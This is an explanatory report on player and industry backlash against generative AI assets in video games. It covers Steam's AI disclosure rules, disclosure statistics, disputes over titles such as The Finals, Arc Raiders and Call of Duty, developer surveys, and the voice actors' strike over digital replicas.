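# The player backlash against generative AI in video games, compared with disputes over paid extras and prices

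## What is an AI-made asset, and how do players learn of it?

Game studios have begun to use generative AI to produce pictures, voices, music and text. Many players object in reviews and on forums, and some refuse to buy the games. Players have protested for much longer about paid cosmetic items, loot boxes (paid packages with random contents) and higher prices. Most of those practices became normal in the industry anyway, while players seem to resist AI-made content more strongly. Both claims need testing, because players have rejected some ways of charging them, and many buy games whose use of AI they criticise.

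### The terms

Generative AI means models that learn patterns from existing works and use them to produce new images, sound, text, video or code. An asset is any piece of content in a game, such as a picture, 3D model, voice line, piece of music or text. An AI-made asset is one that generative AI produced wholly or largely. Studios fill unfinished games with placeholders, which are temporary assets they mean to replace before release, and some now use AI tools to make them.

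Players never see some AI output, such as code written with an AI assistant or a picture a designer generates to try out an idea. Other AI-made assets ship with the game. PC Gamer's *The brainbox behind Valve's Steam Labs says the number of Steam releases* gives two modest examples: *My Summer Car* has some AI-generated paintings in the main house, and *Liar's Bar* uses AI for its characters' voices. In a few games, the model generates assets during play. *AI Roguelite* produces text, images and sound effects, and *inZOI* lets players type a description to get a texture for their characters' clothes. The developer cannot check each of these assets beforehand, because it does not exist until a player prompts it.

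Generative AI is easy to confuse with procedural generation, which builds content such as random levels from rules the developers wrote, without a model trained on other people's work. Procedural generation is decades old, and players expect it in some genres. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, concede that a broad definition would make generative AI a branch of procedural generation, but studios and players treat the two as different things. Steam, Valve's PC game store, also separates them, since players vote to give a game the "procedural generation" tag, whereas the developer has to declare generative AI. According to Bazzaz and Cooper, players notice procedural generation by playing, when a level is new each time, and generative AI by reading a label or spotting something odd.

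"AI" in games also has an older meaning, the code that controls computer opponents and decides, for example, when an enemy soldier takes cover. The backlash is not about this kind of AI. The two meanings are easily confused, so when the studio behind *The Quinfall* disclosed AI-made images in the game's interface, it added that it had programmed all the game's other AI itself.

In this report, a monetisation dispute is one over how, or how much, a game charges its players. A paid cosmetic is an item bought for real money that changes how something looks but gives no advantage in play. A loot box is a paid or earned package whose contents depend on chance. A pre-order is a purchase before release, often of a more expensive edition with bonus items or early access. "AI slop" is players' insult for AI-made content that they see as careless or mass-produced. A game's recommendation rate is the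 share of its Steam reviews that recommend it.

### Steam's rules, 2023 to 2026

Valve first responded to AI-made assets by rejecting some games that contained them. In 2023 a developer posted a rejection letter on Reddit, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Developers say Valve blocks AI games from Steam* reproduced part of it. Valve had found art that seemed to rely on other people's copyrighted material, and wrote that "we cannot ship your game while it contains these AI-generated assets" unless the developer could confirm owning the rights. Valve did not ban all such games, and at least one with AI-generated art stayed on sale. In a statement printed in PC Gamer's *Valve is scrutinizing games with AI assets on Steam*, Valve denied that it wanted to discourage the technology. It cited legal uncertainty about the data behind AI models and said its review process reflected copyright law, without mentioning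 what players thought of AI art.

In January 2024 Valve reversed course. It would now release "the vast majority of games that use it", as Kerr (2024), in *Valve welcomes AI games onto Steam*, quoted the announcement, but developers had to declare their use of AI. They do so in a questionnaire that every game must pass through before release. Valve's *Content Survey*, the guide to that questionnaire, divides AI content in two:

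- Pre-generated content is "any kind of content (art/code/sound/etc)" that developers made with the help of AI tools during development. Valve reviews it as it reviews everything else, and the developer promises that none of it is illegal or infringing.
- Live-generated content comes from AI tools while the game is running. The developer must also describe the guardrails that keep the model from producing anything illegal.

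Valve prints much of the developer's answer on the game's store page as the AI disclosure that players read. It also gave players a button for reporting illegal live-generated content, and it refused to carry live-generated adult sexual content. The guide refers briefly to the wider dispute: "Many artists and creators are rightfully concerned about exploitation and misuse."

The 2024 definition was so broad that a game contained code made "with the help of AI tools" if a programmer accepted a few lines from an AI assistant. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, wanted stores to drop such labels. Valve kept them but narrowed the definition. On 16 January 2026 the newsletter GameDiscoverCo published screenshots of a new form, and PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see* quotes its main passage. The form covers AI used in creating content that "ships with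 your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and localisation (translating and adapting the game for other countries). Efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools are "not the focus".

Developers must still answer yes or no, and the question covers the store page and material for Steam's community features as well as the game, according to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. A separate question covers content or code that AI generates during play, with a warning that Valve will pull a game if its guardrails fail.

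Reporters disagreed about how much had changed. VGC ran the headline *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*, while PCGamesN called the new form a clarification. PCGamesN's description is closer to the truth for art, voices and writing in the finished game, because developers had to declare those before and still do. The rules did change for programmers, since the 2024 list of examples included code and the new one doesn't. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* repeats some hard cases that a colleague had raised earlier, including a piece of concept art that was touched up with Photoshop's AI fill and never meant for the public. The 2024 text could be read as requiring a disclosure for that picture, while the 2026 form suggests that none is needed.

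Players also look for evidence of AI themselves. In the reviews that Bazzaz and Cooper read, they pointed to extra fingers, robotic voices and translations that nobody seemed to have proofread, and compared these with what the developer had declared. One reviewer complained that a studio had disclosed only some AI audio when there was plainly more. Another used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to show that a developer had falsely claimed to have been open all along. Players' suspicions can be wrong, or at least denied by the studio. When players suspected AI in the costumes of a remastered Tomb Raider release, its maker Aspyr replied that its own artists had created them.

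### The Tomb Raider remake

A few months after the revision, an AI disclosure for a much bigger Tomb Raider project settled little. *Tomb Raider: Legacy of Atlantis*, Crystal Dynamics' remake of the 1996 original, is due on 12 February 2027. In early June 2026 fans noticed the disclosure on the game's Steam page. The studio stated there that AI-assisted tools had helped with "some early exploration and temporary development content", and that humans had "either replaced or refined" any AI-assisted assets (Nintendo Life, 2026). Some fans swore off the game. Crystal Dynamics answered that "all finished content in the final product is human-crafted".

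Those two statements do not quite match, and Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026) examined the mismatch. If people made everything in the finished game, Valve's January rule did not require a disclosure. The difficulty is the word "refined". If the studio discards an AI-made asset and rebuilds it from scratch, the original never reaches players, so the rule does not apply to it. An asset that an artist retouches and leaves in the game is still content that AI helped to create, so it needs a disclosure however much work the artist put in. AI-made material on the store page would also need one, even if the game itself contained no such material.

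Jeff Adams, the game's experience director, later described a harmless use of AI. When a designer is not sure that an idea for an object deserves the developers' time, an AI tool produces a version to try out in the level. If the idea works, the team designs and builds the object in the usual way. The AI version is a placeholder, and under the 2026 form nobody has to declare it. But Adams was describing only one use of AI, and OpenCritic's *Crystal Dynamics' PR Shuts Down Questions About Tomb Raider* reports that a publicist for the studio cut the interview short before he could say more. Crystal Dynamics may have been cautious, or may have worked from the form's older wording, which covered anything made with AI "during development". Some retouched assets may also remain in the game. The disclosure fits either explanation, and players cannot inspect the finished game until February.

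### How many games carry a disclosure

The share of Steam games that disclose AI use has risen quickly. Ichiro Lambe, a developer who once consulted for Valve, counted disclosures across the whole catalogue. WN Hub's *A study reveals that 7% of the entire game catalog on Steam* reports that he found them on 1.1% of games in April 2024 and 7% (7,818 of about 114,126) on 13 July 2025. New games disclose AI far more often than old ones. fragwyz (2026), in *Three years of AI on Steam*, checked the store pages of all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026 and found that by the end of that period roughly one new game in three had declared AI use when it was submitted. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports on a community analysis of 63,600 releases, which found that half of the games released in October 2026, the latest month available, disclosed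 AI, compared with 1.7% in January 2024.

| Count | Games covered | Share disclosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lambe, in WN Hub | Whole catalogue, April 2024 | 1.1% |
| Lambe, in WN Hub | Whole catalogue, July 2025 | 7% |
| Bazzaz and Cooper | Releases of 2024 | 5.6% |
| Bazzaz and Cooper | Releases of 2025 | 10.3% |
| Lambe, in PC Gamer | Releases of 2025, to mid-July | just under 20% |
| fragwyz | New releases, mid-2026 | about 33% |
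| CriticalPixel | Releases of October 2026 | 49.9% |

The two figures for 2025 cannot both be the correct share of all new games. They differ mostly because the researchers built their lists differently. Lambe used data from Steam itself and had already found 7,818 games by July 2025. Bazzaz and Cooper used SteamDB, an independent database that does not allow automated copying, so they extracted the titles by hand and ended up with 5,970. Their list was too short, either because it was incomplete or because they compiled it earlier, and only a little over 3,000 of the games on it came out in 2024 and 2025.

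A rough check supports the higher figure of about 20% for 2025. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) says that Steam released over 20,000 games that year. Madanamootoo and Alla both have businesses in AI, but they take this total from public data. A tenth of it is about 2,000 games, and if releases came at an even pace, Lambe had already found about that many by the middle of July. Late labelling widens the gap further. fragwyz used archived store pages to date the disclosures and found that 22% of the AI games with significant revenue had added theirs after release, many of them around the rule change of January 2026. The share for any past year therefore keeps rising after the year ends. Even 20% is probably low, since the share was still growing when Lambe counted. VGC mistakenly gave Lambe's total of nearly 8,000 as the number of AI games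 released in the first half of 2025 alone, which would have been most of the games released in that period.

The October figure also calls for some caution, because it covers a single month and fragwyz, working from data up to July, had not expected the share to reach half before 2027 or 2028. Still, the share is clearly rising. Labelled games account for most of the recent growth in Steam's releases. Dent (2026) reported in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules* that Valve changed its release procedure in November 2026 to clear a backlog of new titles, many of them made with AI. Developers must now run their own game through Steam for at least five minutes before Valve will review it.

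All these counts depend on what developers declare. Valve's staff compare the answers with the game before release, but AI-made pictures aren't always recognizable, and players keep finding uses that nobody disclosed. The true share is therefore probably higher, although some games carry labels they don't need, either left over from the years when code counted or added out of caution. The label also doesn't show how much AI a game uses. It looks the same on a game with one AI-made painting as on a game that a model writes during play, and the developer's explanation is often a single short line. Half of new releases is also far from half of what people play, since about 28% of games on Steam never get a review, by fragwyz's count.

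## What happened in the main disputes?

### *The Finals*, 2023

The first big dispute was about the voices in *The Finals*, a team shooter staged as a virtual game show. Embark Studios, a Swedish developer owned by the publisher Nexon, opened a free public test of the game in late October 2023. Embark had made many of the commentators' and contestants' lines with text-to-speech, software that reads typed text aloud in a voice based on a real person's.

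Players learned from an old podcast that AI supplied nearly all the voices in The Finals. Carter (2023), in *Embark Studios' The Finals uses text-to-speech AI for in-game voices*, reported that the voice actor Gianni Matragrano had found the recording, in which Andreas Almström, an audio designer at Embark, explained how the voices were made. Embark's staff had recorded grunts of effort themselves because the software could not yet produce them. Almström thought the rest was good enough and felt that a slightly artificial tone suited a virtual game show. The main attraction was speed. PC Gamer's *The Finals uses AI text-to-speech because it can produce lines* quoted the studio as saying that new lines took "hours rather than months", so the commentary could keep up with changes to the game.

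Regmi reports in *The Finals players slam use of “awful” AI voiceovers over real actors* that some players called the voices "lazy and unethical" and accused Embark of being excited about replacing actors. People also disliked how the voices sounded. Axios noted in *Human actors helped make new video game's AI voices, studio says* (2023) that Paul Tassi of Forbes enjoyed the game but complained of an odd cadence and "weird breathing".

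Embark's communications director, Sven Grundberg, told Axios that actors recorded some of the game's lines because software could not imitate the chemistry between performers, and that the game used text-to-speech for call-outs during play. The synthetic voices were based on professional actors and Embark employees. Carter, who had first written that AI produced every line, added this correction to his article. Grundberg did not say whether the professionals had agreed to this use of their voices.

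The dispute did not stop people from playing. On 31 October, the day after Carter's story, the test reached nearly 250,000 simultaneous players on Steam. Embark kept using text-to-speech. *The Finals*, which is free to play, was still growing two years later, and GamesMarket reports that its revenue rose year on year with an update in December 2025.

### Call of Duty, 2024–25

In December 2024 Activision updated its shooter *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* with a new loading screen that showed a painting of Santa Claus as a zombie. Video Games Chronicle's *Call of Duty’s Steam page confirms generative AI use* lists details that made players suspect generative AI, including odd ribbons on Santa's parcel and a left hand in an unnatural pose. Inverse's *Call Of Duty's AI Disclosure Isn't Enough* notes that the other hand had six fingers. A picture advertising an event in the game's Zombies mode showed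 a gloved hand with what looked like six fingers and no thumb.

Players then went back through the game's other art. According to a news report reposted on the forum Sameteem, one Reddit user picked out three suspect images in bundles that Activision sold for real money. This made the dispute more serious, because Activision might be charging extra for pictures that had cost it almost nothing to make. Fans demanded that it disclose any AI art in the bundles. Geek News Central (2025) reports that players also saw signs of AI in holiday posts from two of the studios behind the series, and that Activision had advertised jobs for people with generative AI skills.

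Activision responded in February 2025 with one sentence on the game's Steam page: "Our team uses generative AI tools to help develop some in game assets." Valve had required such disclosures for over a year by then. The sentence didn't identify specific images, so players learned that the game used AI somewhere, as they had suspected, but not whether AI had made the Santa or anything they had paid for. Players then posted a flurry of negative reviews on Steam.

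The next Call of Duty game, *Black Ops 7*, came out in November 2025. Players posted images they believed to be AI-made more quickly than before, and the Steam page again carried a disclosure. This time Activision defended the practice, telling reporters that the tools "empower" its teams, according to PCGamesN's *Activision confirms Black Ops 7 uses gen-AI tools for assets*. The bad reviews and the mockery of the Santa had not persuaded the company to give up the tools. By January 2026, an exasperated critic had accused Call of Duty and its rival *Battlefield 6* of competing to slip the most bad AI art into their games, in *'We don't use AI…to replace people,' claims Arc Raiders CEO*.

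### *Arc Raiders*, 2025–26

Embark released its second game, *Arc Raiders*, on 30 October 2025 for about $40. It is an extraction shooter, in which players collect equipment in a dangerous area and lose what they carry if they fail to get out alive. The game uses text-to-speech mostly for its ping system. When a player marks an object or place for teammates, the character names it aloud, so Embark needs a spoken line for every item, location and compass direction, and more lines with each update.

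Embark stated on the Steam page for *Arc Raiders* that it "may use procedural- and AI-based tools to assist with content creation". Its staff then made this vague admission even less clear. The design director, Virgil Watkins, told PCGamesN that the game "in no way uses generative AI whatsoever". The only machine learning he mentioned was used to teach the game's large walking robots to move. When asked about voices, he confirmed that the game had the same text-to-speech as *The Finals*. Another senior developer made a similar denial to Eurogamer.

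PC Gamer's *Arc Raiders' use of AI highlights the tension and confusion* objected that creating speech an actor never spoke is surely generative, and by the usual definition it is. Watkins's denial therefore cannot be true of the game's voices, though it may well be true of its pictures and its robots' movement.

Watkins was clearer about the actors than Grundberg had been in 2023. He explained that Embark hires them under contracts that allow it to use their voices in this way. Patrick Söderlund, the head of the studio, gave more detail in a March 2026 interview, which Carcasole quotes at length in *Embark Made ARC Raiders at a Fraction of the Cost*. He said Embark pays actors for their time in the recording booth and, for some uses, also pays them for permission to license their voices through text-to-speech. So the actors in *Arc Raiders* seem to have consented and been paid, contrary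 to the charge that Embark took their voices without asking.

It does not settle the worry about jobs. PC Gamer's writer suspected that most voice actors would gladly come in every month or two to read out a list of item names, and that small repeat job no longer exists. Eurogamer's reviewer, Rick Lane, was much harsher. He called the synthetic voices "abhorrent" on both ethical and artistic grounds and gave the game two stars out of five. 80 Level reported that his verdict divided players. Few other critics scored the game so low. *ARC Raiders* averages 87 out of 100 on OpenCritic, which collects reviews, and both IGN and GameSpot gave it nine out of ten, although one of the favourable reviewers also called the AI voices a black mark.

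In November Junghun Lee, chief executive of Embark's owner Nexon, defended the technology, arguing that AI was by then standard across game development, according to Outlook Respawn's *AI Use in Arc Raiders Draws Industrywide Debate* (2025). OpenCritic's *Baldur's Gate 3 Actor Neil Newbon Says Games Like Arc Raiders Should* reports that the next month Newbon urged developers to go back and record AI-voiced lines properly, since doing so costs "peanuts" compared with the rest of a game's budget. By February 2026 Embark was complaining that the backlash had become "sensational", according to Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026).

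Embark then partly gave way. Söderlund said in the March interview that it had re-recorded some of the lines with actors since the launch. "A real professional actor is better than AI; that's just how it is," he said. It is uncertain how many lines Embark replaced. Söderlund spoke of "some", while PC Gamer's *Embark CEO says 'a real professional actor is better than AI'* reported that the studio had begun to phase out "a lot" of the synthetic voice work. Embark still uses AI, according to both accounts. Söderlund described it as a production tool that lets designers try out fifteen versions of a line before an actor records the best one.

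He also played down its importance, saying the studio kept its costs low, at perhaps a quarter of what a comparable game needs, mainly through better tools and working methods. Around the launch he had sounded more ambitious, telling the podcast The Game Business that Embark aimed to work "100 times faster", partly through machine learning. The two accounts are compatible, but players who had heard the earlier one understandably doubted his assurances that AI would not replace people.

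The game sold well despite this. According to GamesMarket, it had sold 14 million copies by February 2026, 1.6 million of them in about a month, and had peaked at 960,000 simultaneous players in January. Sales then slowed sharply. GamesBeat's *Nexon reports ARC Raiders surpassed 16.3M sold to date in June quarter* gives the quarter's sales as 800,000. In November, Berlik's *ARC Raiders sprzedało się w 17 milionach kopii* (2026) reported a total of more than 17 million, a marked loss of interest among players, and Nexon's forecast of lower revenue at the end of the year. A large update and a trial mode without combat between players had failed to stop people leaving.

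AI is an unlikely cause of this decline. The game sold fastest in its first months, when it had the most synthetic lines and criticism was loudest. In an August feature built around an interview with the executive producer, GamesBeat gave a different reason: some players had lost patience with Embark's experiments in matchmaking, the system that decides who plays against whom. The synthetic voices may still have put off some buyers at the start, since a game can sell 17 million copies and still lose a few hundred thousand buyers who object on principle. Sales totals cannot show whether that happened.

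### December 2025

Three disputes followed within a single month, none of them over AI content that was in a finished game at the time. In early December Running With Scissors, which makes the violent comic shooter series Postal, announced a spin-off called *Postal: Bullet Paradise*. Fans who watched the trailer pointed to graphics they believed were AI-made, and the company cancelled the game within days.

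Goonswarm Games, the separate studio developing the game, lost the most. Newser's *AI Infiltrates Video Games, and Gamers Aren't Having It* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting, says that Goonswarm closed after six years of work. The studio blamed accusations, threats and harassment, but later conceded that some of the concerns about its images were valid. The players who judged the trailer by eye were therefore at least partly right. Now that the project has ended, nobody outside the studio is likely to find out how much of the game itself contained AI-made art.

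Larian, the Belgian studio that made *Baldur's Gate 3*, faced a backlash over AI images that players would never have seen. In mid-December its chief executive, Swen Vincke, said in an interview that the studio was using generative tools to "explore ideas" for its next game, *Divinity*. After what Newser calls a firestorm, he said that artists used AI only to produce reference images, which they might otherwise look for in books or on the web before drawing anything themselves. In January 2026 the studio promised that *Divinity* would not rely on AI imagery at all.

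In effect, Larian gave up a use of AI that Valve's form, revised that same month, does not require developers to declare. The players who protested were applying a stricter rule than the store's. They objected to AI having any part in the creative work, even if artists made every picture in the finished game. Larian had an obvious reason to give in, since years of goodwill had made *Divinity* eagerly awaited, and looking up references without AI takes an artist only some time.

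The third case concerned *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive. It won Game of the Year at The Game Awards, the industry's best-known ceremony, on 11 December. A week later the Indie Game Awards, a smaller event for independent developers, gave it the Game of the Year and Debut Game awards. The organisers took both back within days, after Sandfall acknowledged that it had tried out AI-generated images during development.

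Sandfall had used some of those images as placeholders and overlooked them when it released the game in April. It soon replaced them in a patch, so by December they had been gone for months. Even so, the organisers could hardly have let the prizes stand without breaking their own rules, however small the images were. They did not accept games made with generative AI, and Sandfall had assured them when it entered that it had used none.

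The episode is weaker evidence of what players think than it appears. The organisers of one event withdrew the awards, but The Game Awards let its own prize stand, and the game's many admirers did not turn against it. The case does show how easily temporary content becomes permanent. Most people would consider a placeholder harmless if it is removed before release, but a studio that fills a large game with AI-made placeholders has to find every one.

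### June 2026

The developer of *1666: Amsterdam*, an unfinished action game, made the same kind of mistake by including AI-made assets in the game's free prologue. On 10 June 2026, *1666 Amsterdam dev apologizes for AI in prologue demo* (Gerblick, 2026) reported that the developer had apologized, called the matter an "oversight" and promised that the full game would contain no AI-generated assets. This promise is narrower than Larian's because it covers only the released game, so the developer can still use AI to try out ideas during development.

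In the same month that Crystal Dynamics was defending its *Tomb Raider* remake, Sega met a significant backlash when it presented a new *Crazy Taxi*, a revival of its old arcade driving series, as an AI-assisted production, according to TechSpot's *Palworld's studio won't use generative AI because "gamers don't want it"* (2026). Pocketpair, the Japanese studio behind *Palworld*, had already been accused of using AI for the game's creatures. Its head of publishing, John Buckley, now said that if players did not want generative AI, there was not much to discuss.

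### What the cases share and where they differ

| Game | What AI made | State of the game | What the studio or publisher did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Finals* | Many voice lines | Public test | Explained the system and kept it |
| *Black Ops 6* and *7* | "Some" assets, never identified | On sale | Disclosed AI use and continued |
| *Arc Raiders* | Voice lines, mostly for pings | On sale | Kept the system, re-recorded some lines |
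| *Postal: Bullet Paradise* | Some of the images, by the developer's later admission | Just announced | Cancelled the game |
| *Divinity* | Reference images for artists | In development | Gave up AI imagery |
| *Clair Obscur* | Placeholders left in by mistake | On sale | Had already replaced them |
| *1666: Amsterdam* | Assets in the free prologue | Prologue out, full game in development | Apologised, promised none in the full game |

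Nearly all the objections concerned work that an artist or actor would otherwise have done. AI-written code drew little criticism, and players did not complain about the machine learning that moves the robots in *Arc Raiders*. Otherwise, the anger had little to do with how much AI content reached players. *Arc Raiders* has synthetic speech in every match, and Larian intended its AI images only for internal use, but both studios spent weeks explaining themselves.

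Being open about AI use did not protect companies either. Vincke volunteered that Larian was using it, and Sega announced its use of AI with the game. Both had a worse week than if they had kept quiet. That gives studios a reason to say little, which may be why so many disclosures are as uninformative as Activision's. But secrecy also hurts studios if the truth comes out. Sandfall lost its awards partly because it had given the organisers a false assurance, and the Santa did more damage because it had circulated for two months before Activision admitted anything.

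The outcomes did not depend consistently on a studio's size or on whether its game was already on sale. Activision, the largest developer here, conceded least, and Goonswarm, one of the smallest, went out of business, but Larian, a big and wealthy studio, retreated further than Embark did. Most of the retreats came before release, when a studio still has every copy to sell, but Embark refused to back down over *The Finals* while that game was still in testing.

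How much a studio would lose by giving way explains more of the pattern, though with so few cases this is a guess. Larian could do without AI reference images at little expense, and the developer of *1666: Amsterdam* only had to keep AI-made assets out of a game it was still building. For Embark, dropping text-to-speech would mean booking actors for every new item in two games that it updates constantly, so it replaced some of the lines and kept the system. Even the Postal cancellation fits, because Running With Scissors owned the series and wanted to protect its name, while most of the six years of work belonged to someone else. This would also explain why players have won promises about concept art and placeholders more easily than about anything a studio relies on. Industry veterans quoted by Newser say the big studios already use AI behind the scenes and are unlikely to stop.

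These are also the cases that made the news. Thousands of games on Steam carry an AI disclosure, but very few have set off a dispute this large. That seems to require fame, a beloved series or an especially bad picture as well. The list therefore gives a fair idea of how a dispute unfolds, but it is a poor guide to how likely a studio is to face one.

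## How have artists, voice actors, developers and streamers responded?

### The industry's own survey

Many people who make games also dislike generative AI, and their opinion of it has worsened fast. The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual trade event, surveys people across the industry about the technology's impact. In 2024, 18% said the impact was negative. That share rose to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). The share who said it was positive fell from 21% in 2024 to 7% in 2026.

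According to heise's *Game industry*, more than 2,300 people answered in 2026, compared with about 3,000 the year before. Just over half of the 2026 respondents lived in the United States, and GDC acknowledges that the sample is far from representative of developers worldwide. GDC also changed the survey in 2026 and advises against most comparisons with earlier years, though it makes this one itself. As part of the changes, it tried to reach more investors, marketers and other people outside development. The business side of the industry likes AI better than artists and designers do, so a sample with more such people should have produced a smaller negative share, which makes the rise more believable.

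Artists were the most negative, at 64%, followed closely by game designers and writers (63%) and programmers (59%). Among executives and people in business operations, 19% saw a positive impact, nearly three times the overall figure. GDC's figures also show that senior managers use the tools more than their staff do (47% against 29%). Since executives are among those who like the tools best, this is evidence against GDC's suggestion that people in the industry like AI less the more they know about it.

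Overall, 36% of respondents used generative AI at work, including 30% of those at game studios and 58% of those at publishers, marketing agencies and support companies. Of those users, 81% used it for research or ideas, and about half used it for code or for chores such as email. Only 19% generated assets with it, or about 7% of all respondents. One designer told GDC about hiding all use of AI for fear of a backlash, which is another reason to think that Steam disclosures miss some AI use.

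The survey also found that 17% of respondents had been laid off in the previous twelve months and 28% in the previous two years, or a third of those in the United States. Nearly half of those laid off were still looking for work. When GDC asked what reason the company had given, 43% of those affected named restructuring and 38% budget cuts, while fewer than one in ten named automation or AI. In their own words, workers blamed AI as well as mismanagement, greed and tariffs. The official reasons probably understate AI's role, because employers may not want to admit that they replaced someone with software. AI can also lead to job losses without taking over anyone's work. A programmer in India complained that investors wanted their money back from games so that they could put it into AI.

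### The actors' strike and Darth Vader

Voice actors had a more specific fear, that companies would copy their voices and then stop hiring them. SAG-AFTRA, the US union for screen and voice actors, struck against major game companies for 320 days, from July 2024 to June 2025 (Network ISA, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*). Pay was also in dispute, but AI was reportedly the main obstacle to a deal (PC Gamer, *The videogame voice actors' strike officially ends as performers ratify agreement*). The union wanted companies to get performers' consent and pay them before using a digital replica, an AI-generated version of a performer's voice or likeness.

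Members approved a new contract in July 2025 with 95% of the vote. Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's commentary on the final text, sets out most of the rules on replicas:

- The company needs the performer's written consent, in a separate document or a rider with its own signature, and must describe the intended use in reasonable detail. It has to say, for example, whether the replica will generate speech live during play.
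- For most uses, the company cannot collect consent for future games when it first hires the performer. It has to come back and negotiate.
- The performer earns money for each line that the replica of their voice speaks, with a line counted as roughly ten words.
- Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a replica and how it worked out the pay.

Performers can also suspend their consent to new AI material during a strike, as GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025) reports. Otherwise, a company could keep producing a striking actor's lines with AI.

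The contract does not ban synthetic voices, and a licence like the one Embark describes for *Arc Raiders* could in principle fit its terms. The contract also exempts ordinary processing such as noise reduction and pitch adjustment, and it binds only the companies that signed it. The actors won control over copies of themselves, but not a guarantee of work.

The difference became clear in May 2025, during the strike, when Epic Games added a Darth Vader to its shooter *Fortnite* who spoke in an AI-generated version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones, who had died the year before, had reportedly signed over the rights to his voice, so consent was not the problem. SAG-AFTRA said it celebrated the right of members and their estates to control their replicas, but it objected on behalf of the other actors who used to imitate Vader in games and had lost that work.

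The union filed an unfair labour practice charge against Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such complaints. It accused the company of replacing union work with AI voices without giving notice or a chance to bargain, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The law firm Proskauer therefore reads the case as a dispute about procedure rather than technology. That is legally correct, but the union wanted to bargain because the technology was taking work from its members. In April 2026, Epic nevertheless gave people who build their own *Fortnite* levels a tool for adding AI characters that talk with players, according to an update to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

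### Why many developers refuse the tools

In the summer of 2026, GamesRadar published two features on developers who avoid generative AI. *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI* (Wood, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 people, whose credits include *Dispatch*, *Dragon Age* and *Marvel Rivals*. *It creates lesser games* (GamesRadar+, 2026) focuses on about 25 independent developers, who consistently said they weren't interested in generative AI, even though it promises to save money.

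Their reasons were partly practical. They saw AI as a threat to their reputation, a legal risk too great for a small company, or not much use. Some called it a trap for beginners, and a student who answered the GDC survey similarly said that using AI would get in the way of learning to make games. Others enjoy the work. "Making things is the whole point, so why would you not?" asked Bradley Boothe, one of the makers of *Queen's Domain*.

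These interviews show why some developers refuse to use AI, but not how many do, since a reporter chose whom to interview. In the GDC survey, about 1,600 respondents wrote down what guided their decisions on AI, and about 30% of the answers opposed using it for anything. That figure is approximate because GDC sorted the answers with its own AI tool. The main objections GDC lists are the source of the training data, the energy the models consume and the risk to jobs. Still, that share is hard to reconcile with the Nexon chief executive's advice to assume that every game company uses AI. Several independent studios, including Strange Scaffold, flatly denied that every company does in GamesRadar+'s *We would rather cut off our own arms*.

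Pocketpair's reason for avoiding generative AI is more commercial. Its chief executive, Takuro Mizobe, said in 2024 that the company did not want to "actively pursue something that upsets people", according to Automaton's *Palworld dev shares stance on generative AI in future games*. Pocketpair had not always avoided the technology, having earlier released *AI: Art Impostor*, a small game built around AI art. When John Buckley said in 2026 that players did not want AI, he also told GamesRadar that the company's many artists "like doing stuff themselves", according to PC Gamer. He saw no sense in replacing them and provoking a backlash. Pocketpair also funds other studios' games, and GosuGamers reports that it turns away those that rely on AI.

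### The case for using them

Developers who favour AI often argue that a small team has to choose between using it and leaving something out. A solo developer in Germany told GDC, "It is worse to NOT make the game." Frost Giant, the studio behind the strategy game *Stormgate*, used AI tools to animate characters' portraits as they speak. Its head, Tim Morten, said in Creative Bloq's *Is the AI backlash overblown?* that nobody on the team had time to do it by hand. The developers tried the game with and without the moving faces and preferred it with them. Morten said some players complained, but most were "fine" with it.

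Others value the time AI saves them on dull work. An Australian solo developer named Gibbs told Startup Daily that he could now prototype a new feature in a couple of days instead of a couple of weeks. He also found that AI tended to make everything look generic, so he wanted the main ideas to stay his own. A neurodivergent marketing consultant in the GDC survey used AI to break large projects into manageable tasks. PlayStation also says the tools remove repetitive work, and Tim Sweeney of Epic expects them to help games like *Destiny*, which constantly need new material.

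Some of the bigger promises about AI come from people with a commercial interest in it. Simon Davis, the founder of GOAT Gaming, told Hult (2025) that one person working with AI would soon build a billion-dollar game company. *Generative AI in Game Development* (Ternar, Denisova and colleagues, 2026), which combines ten interview, survey and classroom studies of people making games, provides better evidence on whether the tools save time. In these studies, AI helped with early ideas and rough prototypes, and it let more people try making a game. But the time saved was often lost later, because somebody had to correct the output and make it fit the rest of the game. Professional art teams did not finish background pictures any faster with AI, and students with a precise brief worked faster by hand.

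The ten studies date from 2023 to 2025, and image and code models have improved a great deal since. More than half of the studies also had notable weaknesses in method. Their results therefore don't reliably show what the tools can do now, though they explain why the early versions didn't impress experienced artists.

Small teams can also misjudge the trade-offs of using AI. *Vapor World: Over the Mind*, a platform game by the studio ALIVE, went on sale unfinished in August 2026 with AI-made voices and cutscenes. Its director, Young Kim, had thought AI would achieve a standard the studio couldn't reach with its own resources, and leave more time for the game itself. After a poor reception, he admitted that players could fairly conclude the game lacked effort, according to GamesRadar+'s *After 25% positive Steam reviews, Soulslike dev realizes people hate AI slop*.

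Many developers compromise. One solo developer in Washington State told GDC that competing without AI was impossible, but refused to put any of its output into the game.

### Epic and Poncle

Disagreement among developers can now affect deals between companies. On 17 June 2026 Epic presented plans to build more AI into the next version of Unreal Engine, software many studios use to make games. It had also published a video that week showing its artists using generative AI to develop characters and settings for *Fortnite*. At the presentation, Epic also announced that characters from several other games would appear in *Fortnite*, including some from *Vampire Survivors*, a hit by the British studio Poncle.

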